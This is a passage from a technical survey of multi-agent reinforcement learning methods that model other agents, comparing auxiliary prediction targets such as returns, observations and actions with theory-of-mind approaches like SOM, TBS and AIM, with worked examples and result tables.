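The extra encoders add fairly little computing time. On one processor, MIX took 5.2 milliseconds per decision and LIAM took 2.7. Training took 4.3 hours with MIX, 3.4 with LIAM and 8.5 with OMG, including the time to pretrain OMG's autoencoder.

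### InfoNCE: recognising the right return

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss and applied it to speech, images, text and reinforcement learning. In MIX, the network doesn't output a number for the return. It receives a batch of returns from different moments of play and has to pick out the one that followed the current embedding.

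Let Rₜ be the sum of the ego agent's next H rewards. The decoder turns the embedding into a short vector pₜ, and another layer turns any return R into a vector q(R) of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match:

L_InfoNCE = −log [ exp(pₜ · q(Rₜ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pₜ · q(Rⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum covers every return in the batch, including the correct one. The temperature τ, which is 0.2 in all four games, controls how strongly differences in the dot product affect the result. Here is an example with a batch of four returns:

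| Return | Dot product | Divided by 0.2 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.09 |
| −1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

The loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.44. Guessing would give each return a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39. With a temperature of 1, the same dot products would give the correct return a probability of only 0.33.

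Van den Oord and colleagues show that the loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the two quantities being matched is at least log N − L_InfoNCE, where N is the number of samples to choose from. If the average loss in the example were 0.44, the embedding would carry at least 1.39 − 0.44 = 0.95 nats of information about the return (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

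InfoNCE's estimate of mutual information can never exceed log N, where N is the number of samples. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove that the estimate is too low even when the true value is within that limit. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with 4 samples and 1.93 with 64. They changed the loss so that it estimates mutual information much more accurately, but the resulting representations did no better on downstream tasks. So if InfoNCE works well in MIX, maximising mutual information may not be the reason.

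Sparse rewards also limit this loss. Two equal returns get the same score, so if one of the three wrong returns in the example equalled the correct one, the correct one could never get a probability above 0.5. In the foraging game, H is 2 and there are five food items, so at most ten steps of a 50-step episode have a non-zero return. Most of the returns in the batch are therefore zero.

### Why use a contrastive loss for a single number?

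van den Oord and colleagues designed InfoNCE for data such as images, where predicting every detail wastes a network's capacity. That argument doesn't apply to a return, which is a single number. It would apply better to observations and future states, but MIX uses squared error for those. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues chose InfoNCE for returns because the link between the current observation and future reward is more complex.

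Squared error trains the decoder to predict only the average return, which is a weakness here. In the predator-prey game, the ego agent is the prey and earns +1 for touching exactly one predator and −1 for touching several. If these outcomes are equally likely, the average is 0, the same as when no predator is near. A contrastive loss can distinguish the two situations, but only if the layer that produces q(R) is non-linear. With a linear layer, the score can only rise or fall steadily with the return, so it can't rate a return of 0 as more likely than both +1 and −1.

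InfoNCE outperformed squared error in one version of the predator-prey game. In the same test, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that matching the full sequence of H rewards worked only slightly better than matching their sum.

Contrastive losses are better for only some targets. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a contrastive method that matched the ego agent's history to the other agent's, and LIAM achieved higher returns. They explain that the matching task was too easy in foraging. If both agents' observations include the other agent's position, the encoder can match the two histories by recording only that position. LIAM's reconstruction task doesn't allow this shortcut.

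### What Proposition 1 proves

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues support the return target with a short proof. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as more outcomes become likely. Write Ent for entropy, ρ for the sequence of the ego agent's next H rewards and Gₜ for its full discounted return. Proposition 1 states that

Ent(Gₜ | oₜ, zʳ) ≤ Ent(ρ) − I(zʳ; ρ) + C

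The left side is the uncertainty about the return that remains when the agent knows its observation oₜ and the return encoder's embedding zʳ. The right side gets lower as the embedding carries more information about the coming rewards.

The proof splits the return into the part from the next H steps and the tail after them:

1. The uncertainty about a sum is never greater than the uncertainties about its parts added together, so the proof can treat the two parts separately.
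2. For the tail, it ignores the embedding. Ignoring information can only raise uncertainty or leave it unchanged. What remains is C, which the encoder can't affect.
3. The first part can be calculated from ρ, so it is at most as uncertain as ρ.
4. Ignoring the observation as well leaves the uncertainty about ρ given the embedding. By the definition of mutual information, this equals Ent(ρ) − I(zʳ; ρ).

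The proof assumes discrete rewards, which all four games have.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the target "directly supports stable value estimation". Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity beneath it, and here the bound may be loose because C can be large. In football, H is 10 and an episode can last 200 steps, so a goal often falls in the tail. Discounting doesn't shrink C, because multiplying a discrete quantity by a constant leaves its entropy the same. Entropy also ignores the size of errors. A return that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1 has the same entropy as one equally likely to be −100 or 100, although the second can cause much larger errors in a value estimate.

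An agent can have low uncertainty about its return and still play badly. For example, an agent that loses every hand of poker by the same amount can predict its return perfectly.

An embedding can also be informative about the future and still omit what the agent needs to choose its action, as Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues show in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). In their four-state example, the representation keeps as much information as possible about the next state, but the objective leaves out the agent's action. Two of the states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities if the agent acts at random, so merging them loses none of this information. But the agent has to act differently in those two states to reach the reward, and with the merged representation it earned half the optimal return. Rakelly and colleagues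 prove that the representation is sufficient for optimal play under any reward function when the objective includes the action.

The return encoder in MIX likewise produces its embedding before the ego agent chooses its next action. Suppose a partner is going either left or right, and the ego agent earns a reward only by going the same way. While the ego agent still picks a side at random, its chance of reward is one half whichever way the partner goes. Predicting returns then doesn't train the encoder to record the partner's side, which the policy needs and the action encoder could supply.

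### Four games and three levels of diversity

| Game | Ego agent's role | Other agents | What the ego agent sees | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | First player | One opponent | Its own card and the bets | 10 |
| Predator-prey | Prey | Three predators | Agents and obstacles within a distance of 0.5 | 5 (10 for unseen opponents) |
| Level-Based Foraging | One of two collectors | One collector | Everything | 5 |
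| Google Research Football | Attacker with the ball | Five defenders and a goalkeeper | Everything | 20 |

Kuhn poker uses three cards. Each player gets one, and the hand ends after a single betting round of two or three steps. An episode contains 33 to 50 hands. At the start of each hand, each player sees the card the other held in the previous hand, so the ego agent can learn its opponent's habits. The six training opponents follow simple rules with different probabilities of bluffing and calling.

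In predator-prey and foraging, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the other agents in advance, at three levels of diversity. At the lowest level, these agents learned only from the game's reward. At the other two, each new agent also received a bonus for acting differently from the average of the agents before it, and this bonus had twice as much weight at the highest level as at the middle one.

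The ego agent trained with the "seen" opponents, while the "unseen" opponents come from a separate set. The football opponents all use the game's built-in AI, so football has no test against unseen opponents. Besides LIAM and OMG, the comparison included MeLIBA, which infers an opponent's character and predicts its actions, and PPO without memory or an opponent model.

MIX earned the most or tied for the most in nearly every setting. Its lead generally grew as the opponents became more diverse. This makes sense because when opponents behave alike, one response works against all of them and there is less to gain from telling them apart. Results were lower and noisier with unseen opponents, but the ranking was similar.

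LIAM matched MIX in Kuhn poker against both seen and unseen opponents. A hand lasts only two or three steps, so looking further ahead adds little, and the opponent's observation includes its hidden card. LIAM did worse in predator-prey and foraging, which Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute to more complex rewards. Papoudakis and colleagues had found that LIAM helped the prey in almost the same predator-prey game, so predicting observations and actions can help there without being the best choice.

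In foraging, OMG matched MIX with seen opponents at no and low diversity, and was slightly ahead of it with unseen opponents at no diversity. OMG was less competitive in football, even though the ego agent could see everything. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suggest that OMG copes less well with complex, high-dimensional states; a football observation has 115 numbers.

### OMG under partial observability

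OMG did worst in predator-prey, where it fell below plain PPO at no diversity. The version tested differed somewhat from Yu and colleagues' design, which relies on the full state and the other agents' past actions. In Kuhn poker and predator-prey, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave OMG's inference network only the ego agent's observations, while its training labels still described what all the agents observed.

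Sub-goals can still help an agent with a limited view. With a view radius of two cells and three-step learning, the agent in Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game collected about 95% of an even share of the food (3.5 items) on the sparse map, compared with 77% for the baseline. But the agent had to predict only a destination, not the whole state. Petran and Edelkamp also trained the predictor on recorded games before the agent started learning. In early experiments without this step, the agent learned to ignore the predictions and never started using them.

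The predators' intentions may also be a poor target in this game. Petran and Edelkamp argue that when an opponent follows the learner, the opponent's goal is the learner, which already knows its own position. Since the predators chase the prey, predicting where they will end up may give the prey little information beyond its own position. Knowing which direction they are coming from would still be useful, at least while they are out of sight.

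### Each target on its own

LIAM and OMG differ in more than their targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the target. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore trained PPO with the embedding from just one of the four encoders and no gate, using one version of each game.

| Game | Single targets that did well | MIX in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Observations and future states | Slightly below observations |
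| Predator-prey | Future rewards | About equal to future rewards |
| Foraging | Future rewards | Better than every single target |
| Football | Actions | Better than every single target |

Every target did poorly in at least one game. Future rewards were the best single target in two games but did badly in Kuhn poker. Action prediction was generally weak, except in football, where it was highly competitive.

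The poker result arises because the opponent's observation contains its card, so the observation encoder gets the hidden information directly as a label. The future-state encoder does too, if the hand continues to the next step. The return is a less direct clue to the card, and it doesn't depend on the cards when a player folds.

The comparison supports the claim that the best target depends on the task, but it doesn't give a reliable ranking. The return encoder used a contrastive loss, while the others used squared error. The return target did worse in predator-prey with squared error, so some of its lead there may come from the loss. The future-state encoder looked only one or two steps ahead, so these tests give little evidence about distant sub-goals.

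### What the policy uses

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues estimated how much each encoder contributes to the final embedding by multiplying each feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, then adding up the magnitudes of these products for each encoder. A feature scores high if it is large and a small change in it would change the output a lot.

Each encoder generally accounted for 10% to 45% of the total, and the shares changed during training. The future-reward encoder consistently ranked first in two of the four games. In Kuhn poker, the observation and future-state encoders contributed more, which matches the results for single targets.

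These shares measure how much influence each encoder has, not how much it helps. All four encoders read the same history, so their embeddings probably overlap, and the gate could rely on one embedding for information that another also contains. Removing one encoder at a time and retraining would show more directly whether each is needed.

A second analysis tested whether an embedding trained on the ego agent's own rewards contains information about its opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to identify the opponent, then tested it on 400 others. Their control was an encoder of the same design with random weights, because even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about its inputs.

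In Kuhn poker, predator-prey and foraging, the classifier did better with the return and mixed embeddings than with the control. The control was near chance in Kuhn poker, so almost all the information about the opponent in that game came from training. However, the classifier results don't show whether an agent that can identify its opponent also knows how to respond.

### Is the gate worth having?

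An agent with four prediction tasks might do well without a gate or separate encoders. In foraging, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tried three simpler designs:

- one encoder with as many parameters as the four in MIX, trained on all four targets
- four encoders whose embeddings go to the policy side by side, without a gate
- a gate that selects a single embedding at each step

MIX did better than all three, which suggests that the policy benefits from combining targets at the same moment, not just from switching between them.

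The single encoder also did worse than MIX in football and predator-prey, as did a version of PPO without memory that made all four predictions from its own network. In predator-prey, both beat plain PPO when the prey had a limited view, but not when it could see all the predators. MIX beat plain PPO in both cases. This shows that modelling another agent can help even when its position is visible, since the position doesn't reveal the agent's policy.

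Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues think that part of the reason is interference between the targets. In a shared encoder, the gradient from one prediction error can undo what the encoder learned from another. This is plausible, and it would matter for designs like BEPAL, where several losses train the same hidden state. But a shared encoder's performance also depends on how its losses are weighted, so better weights might reduce the gap.

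The size of MIX doesn't seem to explain its results. It still outperformed the other methods in predator-prey when they had wider encoders, and in foraging when its own encoders were smaller. Each test used five runs and one version of the game.

### Limits for cooperation

None of the four games has a fully shared reward. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, the prey plays against the predators, and the football attacker has no teammates. Foraging comes closest because the two agents must collect some items together, but each agent's reward for doing so depends on its level, and they compete for the remaining food.

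MIX predicts the ego agent's own return. With a strictly shared reward, this would also be the team return, so the method could run unchanged. With individual rewards, the target omits anything that benefits only a teammate. In foraging, for example, an ego agent that leaves an item for a better-placed partner may help the pair collect more food, but its own return over the next two steps doesn't reflect this.

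Only the ego agent learns in these experiments. In each episode it meets one or more fixed-policy opponents drawn at random from a set. If teammates learned too, the encoders' targets would keep shifting, and the gate would have to adjust as the encoders changed. MIX also uses one model for all the other agents together. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave it to future work to give several agents on a team their own such models, and note that the agents' embeddings might then need to be aligned with one another.

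The best cooperative evidence on these targets is Yu and colleagues' StarCraft test, where OMG beat LIAM with unfamiliar teammates. OMG failed in predator-prey, but it had less information there and didn't look as far ahead, so the two results are consistent. The StarCraft result means that the strong results for return prediction in predator-prey and foraging may not carry over to a team with a shared reward.

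## Theory-of-mind agents that infer goals and beliefs

The prediction targets compared so far all train embeddings whose features have no assigned meaning. A theory-of-mind agent instead estimates something people would recognise, such as a teammate's goal, belief or lasting character, and uses that estimate when it acts. If it acts on the estimate "my partner is fetching a plate", it has to keep the component that produces the estimate after training, whereas an agent with an auxiliary loss can drop its decoder.

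Several theory-of-mind agents learn their mental states by predicting actions, so in practice theory of mind overlaps with action prediction. *ToM2Vec* (2026) applies theory of mind to language-model agents, and *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes applying it to world models.

### Character and mental state

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) introduces ToMnet, a network that predicts the behaviour of agents on a grid. ToMnet encodes an agent's behaviour in past episodes as a character embedding, and its behaviour so far in the current episode as a mental-state embedding. It uses both embeddings and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object the agent will eventually take and the cells the agent will visit.

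The best-known experiment is based on a test that psychologists use with children. The observed agents could see only the 5 × 5 cells around them. Each preferred one of four objects but had to visit another cell before going to it. When the agent reached that cell, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent still headed for its preferred object's old location. ToMnet could see the whole grid, yet it predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps, although it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent.

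This version of ToMnet predicted behaviour consistent with a false belief but did not output the belief itself. To make it predict beliefs explicitly, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observed agents to output their beliefs about where each object was, and used these outputs as labels. They acknowledge that such labels are hard to obtain outside a simulation. ToMnet was also only an observer, and they left building it into an acting agent for future work.

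Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, took that step with MeLIBA. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over each partner's permanent character m and changing mental state mₜ. A decoder predicts all the actions the partner will take in the rest of the episode. If bₜ is the distribution at step t, the loss is

L_MeLIBA = −E[log p(future actions | m, mₜ)] + KL(bₜ ‖ bₜ₋₁)

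The second term keeps the belief from changing abruptly. The policy receives the mean and variance of bₜ, so it can act differently when the belief about its partner is uncertain. As in LIAM, the policy's gradient does not update the encoder.

In the cooperative game Treasure Hunt, two agents carry coins to banks of the matching colour. The ego agent's partner follows one of three scripts. Two collect a single colour each, and the third alternates. MeLIBA averaged 10.1 over three runs, compared with 7.7 for a recurrent agent without a prediction loss and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt. A version of MeLIBA without the mental state scored 10.0, so predicting actions helped in this game but separating the mental state from the character did not. The separation did help in a competitive game whose opponents reacted to the ego agent's earlier moves. There, after training, the mental-state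 variable tracked the number of those moves.

MeLIBA's loss does not define what a character or a mental state is. The names describe which variable may change during an episode. Otherwise, MeLIBA is an agent with an action-prediction loss that covers steps further into the future than LIAM's.

### Inferring a goal with the agent's own policy

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling (SOM), in which the ego agent explicitly represents its partner's goal. The agent's policy takes as input the state, its own goal and its estimate of the partner's goal. To update the estimate, the agent applies its own policy from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped, and looks for the partner goal that makes the action it just saw most probable. It searches by gradient descent on the goal estimate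 while holding the network's weights fixed, usually with ten updates per step of the game.

This approach needs no second network or labels for the partner's goal, but it requires a list of possible goals and assumes that the partner behaves as the ego agent would.

The experiments include a direct comparison with an auxiliary loss. In the coin game, each of two agents has a secret colour, one of three. The team's reward is the squared number of coins collected in one agent's colour, plus the squared number in the other agent's colour, minus the squared number in the third colour. Four coins in each agent's colour earn 32 points. Replacing two coins of the partner's colour with two of the third colour lowers the reward to 16.

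Raileanu and colleagues gave one baseline an extra output that predicted the partner's next action, much like the single-network design that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested a year later. Another baseline used a separate prediction network and fed its hidden state to the policy. Both predicted about half of the partner's actions correctly, but they collected as many coins of the useless third colour as of the partner's colour. SOM collected clearly more of the partner's colour and earned more reward over five runs.

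The coin game suits SOM very well because the partner's colour is the information the ego agent lacks, there are only three possible colours, and the policy has an input reserved for it. SOM also won 75–80% of games against the baselines in a competitive recipe game. Its lead was smaller, and it took longer to identify the goal, in a cooperative game in which one agent must stand on a switch to open a door for the other. An agent can't use its own policy to interpret a partner in the other role until it has learned both roles.

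Across the three games, SOM settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin game, raising the number of updates per step from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, while raising it from ten to twenty improved performance by less than 0.45%. The updates also made SOM slower to train than the baselines.

### Inverse planning with Bayes' rule

SOM commits to its single best guess at each step. Bayesian inverse planning keeps a probability for every goal. It assumes that a partner plans reasonably well and asks which goals would make its actions sensible. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, use this approach to infer who is cooperating with whom in a group. For a single partner's goal g, the same calculation is

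P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(βQ_g(s, a))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a to a partner with goal g. β sets how reliably the partner is assumed to choose the best action. At β = 0, its actions are assumed to be random, so they give no evidence about its goal.

Take the partner in the corridor again, and suppose its goal is either station −3 or station +3, with a probability of 0.5 each. Every step costs 1, and β is 0.5. A partner heading for −3 needs three steps if it starts by going left and five if it starts by going right, so it goes left with probability e^−1.5 / (e^−1.5 + e^−2.5) = 0.73. A partner heading for +3 goes left with probability 0.27. If the partner steps left, the update is

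P(−3 | left) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

A second step to the left raises this to 0.88. With β = 2, the first step alone would have raised it to 0.98, so the agent's confidence depends heavily on how competent it assumes its partner is.

If the two candidate goals are −2 and −3, a step to the left is equally likely under both, so their probabilities stay at 0.5. Inverse planning can't separate these plans any earlier than action prediction can, but it does show the ego agent that both destinations are still possible.

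Shum and colleagues argue that goals carry over to new situations better than patterns of movement do. For example, knowing that Bob likes ice cream helps predict where he will go in a new town, more than knowing that he often goes left and then up. Their algorithm's inferences closely matched people's judgments, which supports the algorithm as a model of human reasoning but doesn't show that inverse planning predicts behaviour better than a trained network.

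In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) tested whether such inferences help a team. They built a kitchen game modelled on Overcooked and a planning agent that chooses among subtasks such as chopping an onion or serving a soup. The theory-of-mind version of this agent also infers which subtask each teammate is pursuing. For every subtask, it samples a hundred plans, counts how often each action comes first, and adds one to every count so that no action gets a probability of zero. If there are two subtasks, and a teammate's action begins every sampled plan for the first and none for the second, the first gets a probability of 101/102.

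The ego agent uses only the teammate's latest action and starts from equal probabilities each time, so it does not accumulate evidence as in the corridor example. If a teammate is pursuing the same subtask and is closer to it, the ego agent simply switches to another.

The study had 111 participants, who all played in five kitchens. Some played with a planner of either kind and others with another person. Lim and colleagues also ran teams made up only of agents.

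| Partner | Extra points per kitchen with the theory-of-mind agent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |
| A theory-of-mind agent | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| A planner without theory of mind | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |

A soup served immediately earned 150 points, so the gain with people was slightly less than the value of one such soup per kitchen. Pairs of people still scored highest. The benefit was largest in kitchens where the tasks were far apart and duplicated effort was more wasteful. In simulations with three or four cooks, adding a theory-of-mind agent also helped more when the team already had others.

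Because the two planners differ only in the inference and the response to it, comparing them directly tests whether modelling a teammate's intentions helps. However, the baseline planner ignored those intentions completely, and a trained agent with an auxiliary loss would have been a stronger baseline. The planner also can't invent strategies. Some human pairs learned to pass onions across the chopping board, which none of the agents could have learned.

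### Choosing a strategy from predicted intentions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, February 2026) presents TBS (Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection), a method that combines named intentions with learned policies. A common way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to create a varied pool of partners and train one "best-response" policy to do well with all of them. Such a policy often settles on behaviour that works tolerably with the whole pool but hardly adapts to individual partners. TBS is designed to address this weakness.

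TBS trains several specialists and chooses between them during play:

1. Train ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that they develop different habits.
2. Measure how well members of different pairs work together, and group the pairs that are compatible.
3. Train one best-response policy for each group.
4. Train one network per group to predict the intentions of partners from that group, and a global network to predict the intentions of partners from all groups.
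5. With a new partner, find the group network whose predictions are closest to the global network's, and use that group's policy.

The similarity of two pairs is the sum of their scores when they exchange partners, divided by the sum of their scores with their own partners. If each original pair earns 200 points and the mixed pairs earn 120 and 80, the similarity is 200/400 = 0.5. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups automatically, and it found three in one kitchen.

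The intentions come from a hand-made list of 44. There are 11 kinds of interaction, such as dropping an onion in a pot or delivering a dish, and the list counts up to four locations separately. After an episode, the program looks up the partner's next interaction and uses it as the label for every step leading up to it. If the partner doesn't interact with anything again, all 44 labels are zero. The loss for one step is the binary cross-entropy

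L_intention = −Σᵢ [cᵢ log ĉᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − ĉᵢ)]

where cᵢ is 1 if intention i is the true one and 0 otherwise, and ĉᵢ is the predicted probability. The networks' only input is the history of the ego agent's own observations.

Ni and colleagues point out that these labels assume partners don't change their minds on the way or press the wrong button. Each "intention" is a future action taken from the record. It resembles the labels Petran and Edelkamp used for sub-goals, except that people have named each intention.

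To choose a group, TBS compares each group network's predictions with the global network's, not with what the partner then does. For each group, it adds up the KL divergences between the two networks' predictions over all intentions and all steps so far. Suppose the global network gives "pick up an onion" a probability of 0.7, while two group networks give it 0.8 and 0.2. The divergences are 0.03 and 0.53, which favours the first group. This method works only if the global network has learned to recognise different kinds of partner from their behaviour. At the start of an episode, when there is no behaviour to use, TBS picks a policy at random.

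Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens, with both full and limited visibility. The ten test partners were new but had been trained with the same algorithm and the same kind of random bonuses. The baselines were a single best-response policy, a random choice from the pool, and two other selection methods. One picks the pool member that best explains the partner's recent actions. The other, CBPR, also has specialist policies but chooses among them by updating a Bayesian belief.

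TBS had the highest average score of these methods in both conditions. It matched or beat the single best-response policy in six of seven kitchens with full visibility and in all seven with a limited view. In the hardest kitchen, TBS stayed ahead with pools of 5 to 75 training pairs and gained more from larger pools.

The comparison with the single policy is a little unfair because each best-response policy trains for 40 million steps, so three specialists together receive three times as much training as the single policy. CBPR is a better comparison because it also has specialists. TBS scored higher than CBPR on average, but CBPR chose the same action as the agent that had trained with the partner at least as often as TBS did.

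Scores fell when the researchers removed either the selection step or the clustering. Varying the number of groups between two and five made little difference. TBS did best when it updated its choice at every step and used the whole history, which makes sense for partners with stable habits. It would probably need to use a shorter history with a partner that switched strategy late in an episode.

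In the most relevant ablation, Ni and colleagues replaced the list of 44 intentions with lists of 11 and 6, and finally with the game's six basic actions. The average results were similar, with a slight advantage for the more detailed and more meaningful lists. So TBS works almost as well when it predicts basic actions, and most of its benefit seems to come from recognising the kind of partner and having a suitable specialist ready.

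### AIM: what a teammate sees, believes and does

TBS prepares one agent for partners that no longer learn, while Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) train a whole team together in *Think How Your Teammates Think*. Their method, AIM, is named after active inference, a neuroscience theory that links perception, belief and action. Each agent builds three "portraits" of every teammate from its own observations, without communicating.

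The perception portrait estimates what the teammate can see. If a teammate is three cells to the right of the ego agent and an enemy is five cells to the right, the enemy is two cells to the right of the teammate. The program recalculates positions relative to the teammate and keeps only what both agents can see. A recurrent network then summarises the results over time. The portrait can therefore show that a teammate doesn't see an enemy that the ego agent sees, but not what only the teammate sees, such as the colour that LIAM's agent inferred from its teammate's behaviour.

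The belief portrait is an embedding zₜ. A network computes it from the ego agent's own history hₜ and the teammate's index j. The action portrait is a prediction of the teammate's current action, made from the other two portraits. For one teammate, the loss is

L_portrait = λ_mi KL(p(zₜ | hₜ, j) ‖ q(zₜ | hₜ, aʲₜ, j)) − λ_cn cos(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) − λ_ce log â(aʲₜ)

In the first term, p is the distribution from which the ego agent draws zₜ, and q is a second distribution that also depends on the teammate's true action. Wu and colleagues include this term to tie the belief to the action, but it doesn't guarantee this by itself, because it would be zero if q ignored the action and matched p. The middle term rewards beliefs that change slowly. The last term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the teammate's action, which trains zₜ to carry information about the teammate more directly than the first term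 does.

AIM then filters the teammates. An accuracy filter gives agent i's portrait of agent j a score cᵢⱼ, and the agent keeps the k teammates with the highest scores. If C is the table of all scores and Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, the loss is

L_filter = λ_sy‖C − Cᵀ‖ − λ_se Σᵢ cᵢᵢ

The first term trains two agents to give similar scores to their portraits of each other. The second raises each agent's score for its portrait of itself, which is always accurate. Neither term compares a portrait with what the teammate observed, and both are minimized when every agent gives its whole score to itself. Wu and colleagues rely on neural networks tending to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so that portraits resembling real observations also score well. This is plausible, but the score is trained without accuracy labels, so calling it "accuracy" is an overstatement.

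A relevance filter uses attention to weight the remaining teammates, comparing the ego agent's history with each perception portrait. The agent uses the weighted sum of the belief portraits to compute its action values, which QMIX combines into a team value. All the networks train on the sum of QMIX's loss and the two losses above, so reward directly shapes the portraits, unlike in LIAM.

In five runs of each method, Wu and colleagues compared AIM with QMIX, four other cooperative methods, two methods whose agents communicate, and a version of OMG in which all teammates learn. AIM did best on most of the six SMAC maps, and it beat the communicating teams on three that require a division of labour. On SMACv2, it roughly matched or beat those teams. OMG did worse on SMAC, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its agents modelling their teammates independently and so missing patterns of coordination.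 But Yu and colleagues designed OMG for teammates with fixed policies, so the test is probably better evidence of how OMG copes when teammates' policies change than of whether sub-goals are a bad representation.

Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed the belief portrait, the action portrait, the filters or any single loss. The term for slowly changing beliefs and the one for self-scores mattered most. Intermediate values of k worked best, because too many teammates added redundant information. The value is fixed during play, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation.

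Another test compared two points of view for computing the belief portrait. The standard version used the ego agent's history, and the other used the perception portrait, the way the teammate would form its own belief. The table shows win rates in percent on four SMAC maps, whose names list the units on each side.

| Map | AIM, belief from the ego agent's history | AIM, belief from the teammate's view | QMIX |
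|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.0 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 93.3 | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 67.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 58.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 |

The version closer to theory of mind in the ordinary sense did worse on every map. Wu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate perception portraits, whose errors carry over into the beliefs. The more useful "belief" is what the ego agent can infer about its teammate from all of its own observations, which also fairly describes LIAM's embedding.

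### Comparison with auxiliary targets

| | LIAM | SOM | Lim and colleagues' planner | TBS | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | Teammate's observations and actions | Partner's actions | None | Partner's next interaction | Teammates' actions |
| Hand-made list | None | Goals | Subtasks and their values | 44 intentions | None |
| Teammate modelling during play | One encoder | About ten gradient updates per step | A hundred sampled plans per subtask | One network per group and a global one | Portraits of all teammates and two filters |
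| What people can read | Decoded observations and actions | Most likely goal | Probability of each subtask | Probability of each intention | Predicted actions and attention weights |

Few of the differences between the two approaches have been measured. SOM beat an action-prediction loss in the coin and recipe games, and by a smaller margin in the door game. In TBS, named intentions were only slightly better than basic actions. AIM beat a sub-goal method under conditions that method was not designed for. Neither TBS nor AIM is compared with LIAM or return prediction in the published work covered here, so the evidence for preferring explicit mental states to a good auxiliary target comes mostly from small games.

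The claims about computation are based on the methods' designs, not on side-by-side timings. Huang and colleagues note that BEPAL's auxiliary predictions don't make execution more complex, whereas SOM, TBS and the planner must keep making inferences during execution. For TBS, this probably takes little computation compared with training, which took about two GPU-hours per kitchen for the pool, one or two for each specialist, and one to three for the intention networks. The planner needs no training but has to simulate every subtask for every teammate.

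The need for labels separates theory-of-mind methods from others less than it may seem. *MetaMind* (2026) criticises most theory-of-mind methods for needing supervised or centralised training, but LIAM needs its teammates' data too. Explicit beliefs are the exception, because ordinary game records don't show what an agent believed. *MetaMind*'s argument that these methods can't generalise to new partners or group sizes, because they build in the number and roles of the agents, is too sweeping. TBS worked with new partners of a familiar kind, and Lim and colleagues' planner worked in teams of two, three and four.

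The clearest advantage of a named list is that people can read it. A developer can see that TBS predicts a partner will fetch a plate, then check whether the partner does. LIAM's decoder can provide something similar if the developer keeps it, but LIAM's embedding is hard to interpret by itself. None of these experiments tested whether readable intentions helped people work with an agent or find its mistakes.

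A list also causes problems when the partner's goal isn't on it. Suppose the ego agent in the corridor considers only stations −2 and −3, and its partner walks right towards +3. Each step to the right has a probability of 0.27 under either listed goal, so after three steps the two goals still have probabilities of 0.5 each, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. SOM would likewise pick one of its listed goals, and TBS would choose the nearest group however far away it was. Ni and colleagues warn that a list that is too coarse causes a related failure, because it merges different strategies and leads to the wrong specialist.

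An embedding is not restricted to a fixed list of goals, but a network trained on some partners may still misinterpret a very different one, with no sign that it has done so. Inverse planning could at least detect that a partner's goal is not on its list. Three steps to the right have a probability of only 0.02 under each of the two listed goals, and an agent that tracked this probability could switch to a cautious policy when it became too small. Lim and colleagues' planner does not do this, since it considers only the latest action and compares the subtasks with one another.

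## Agents that plan with a learned world model

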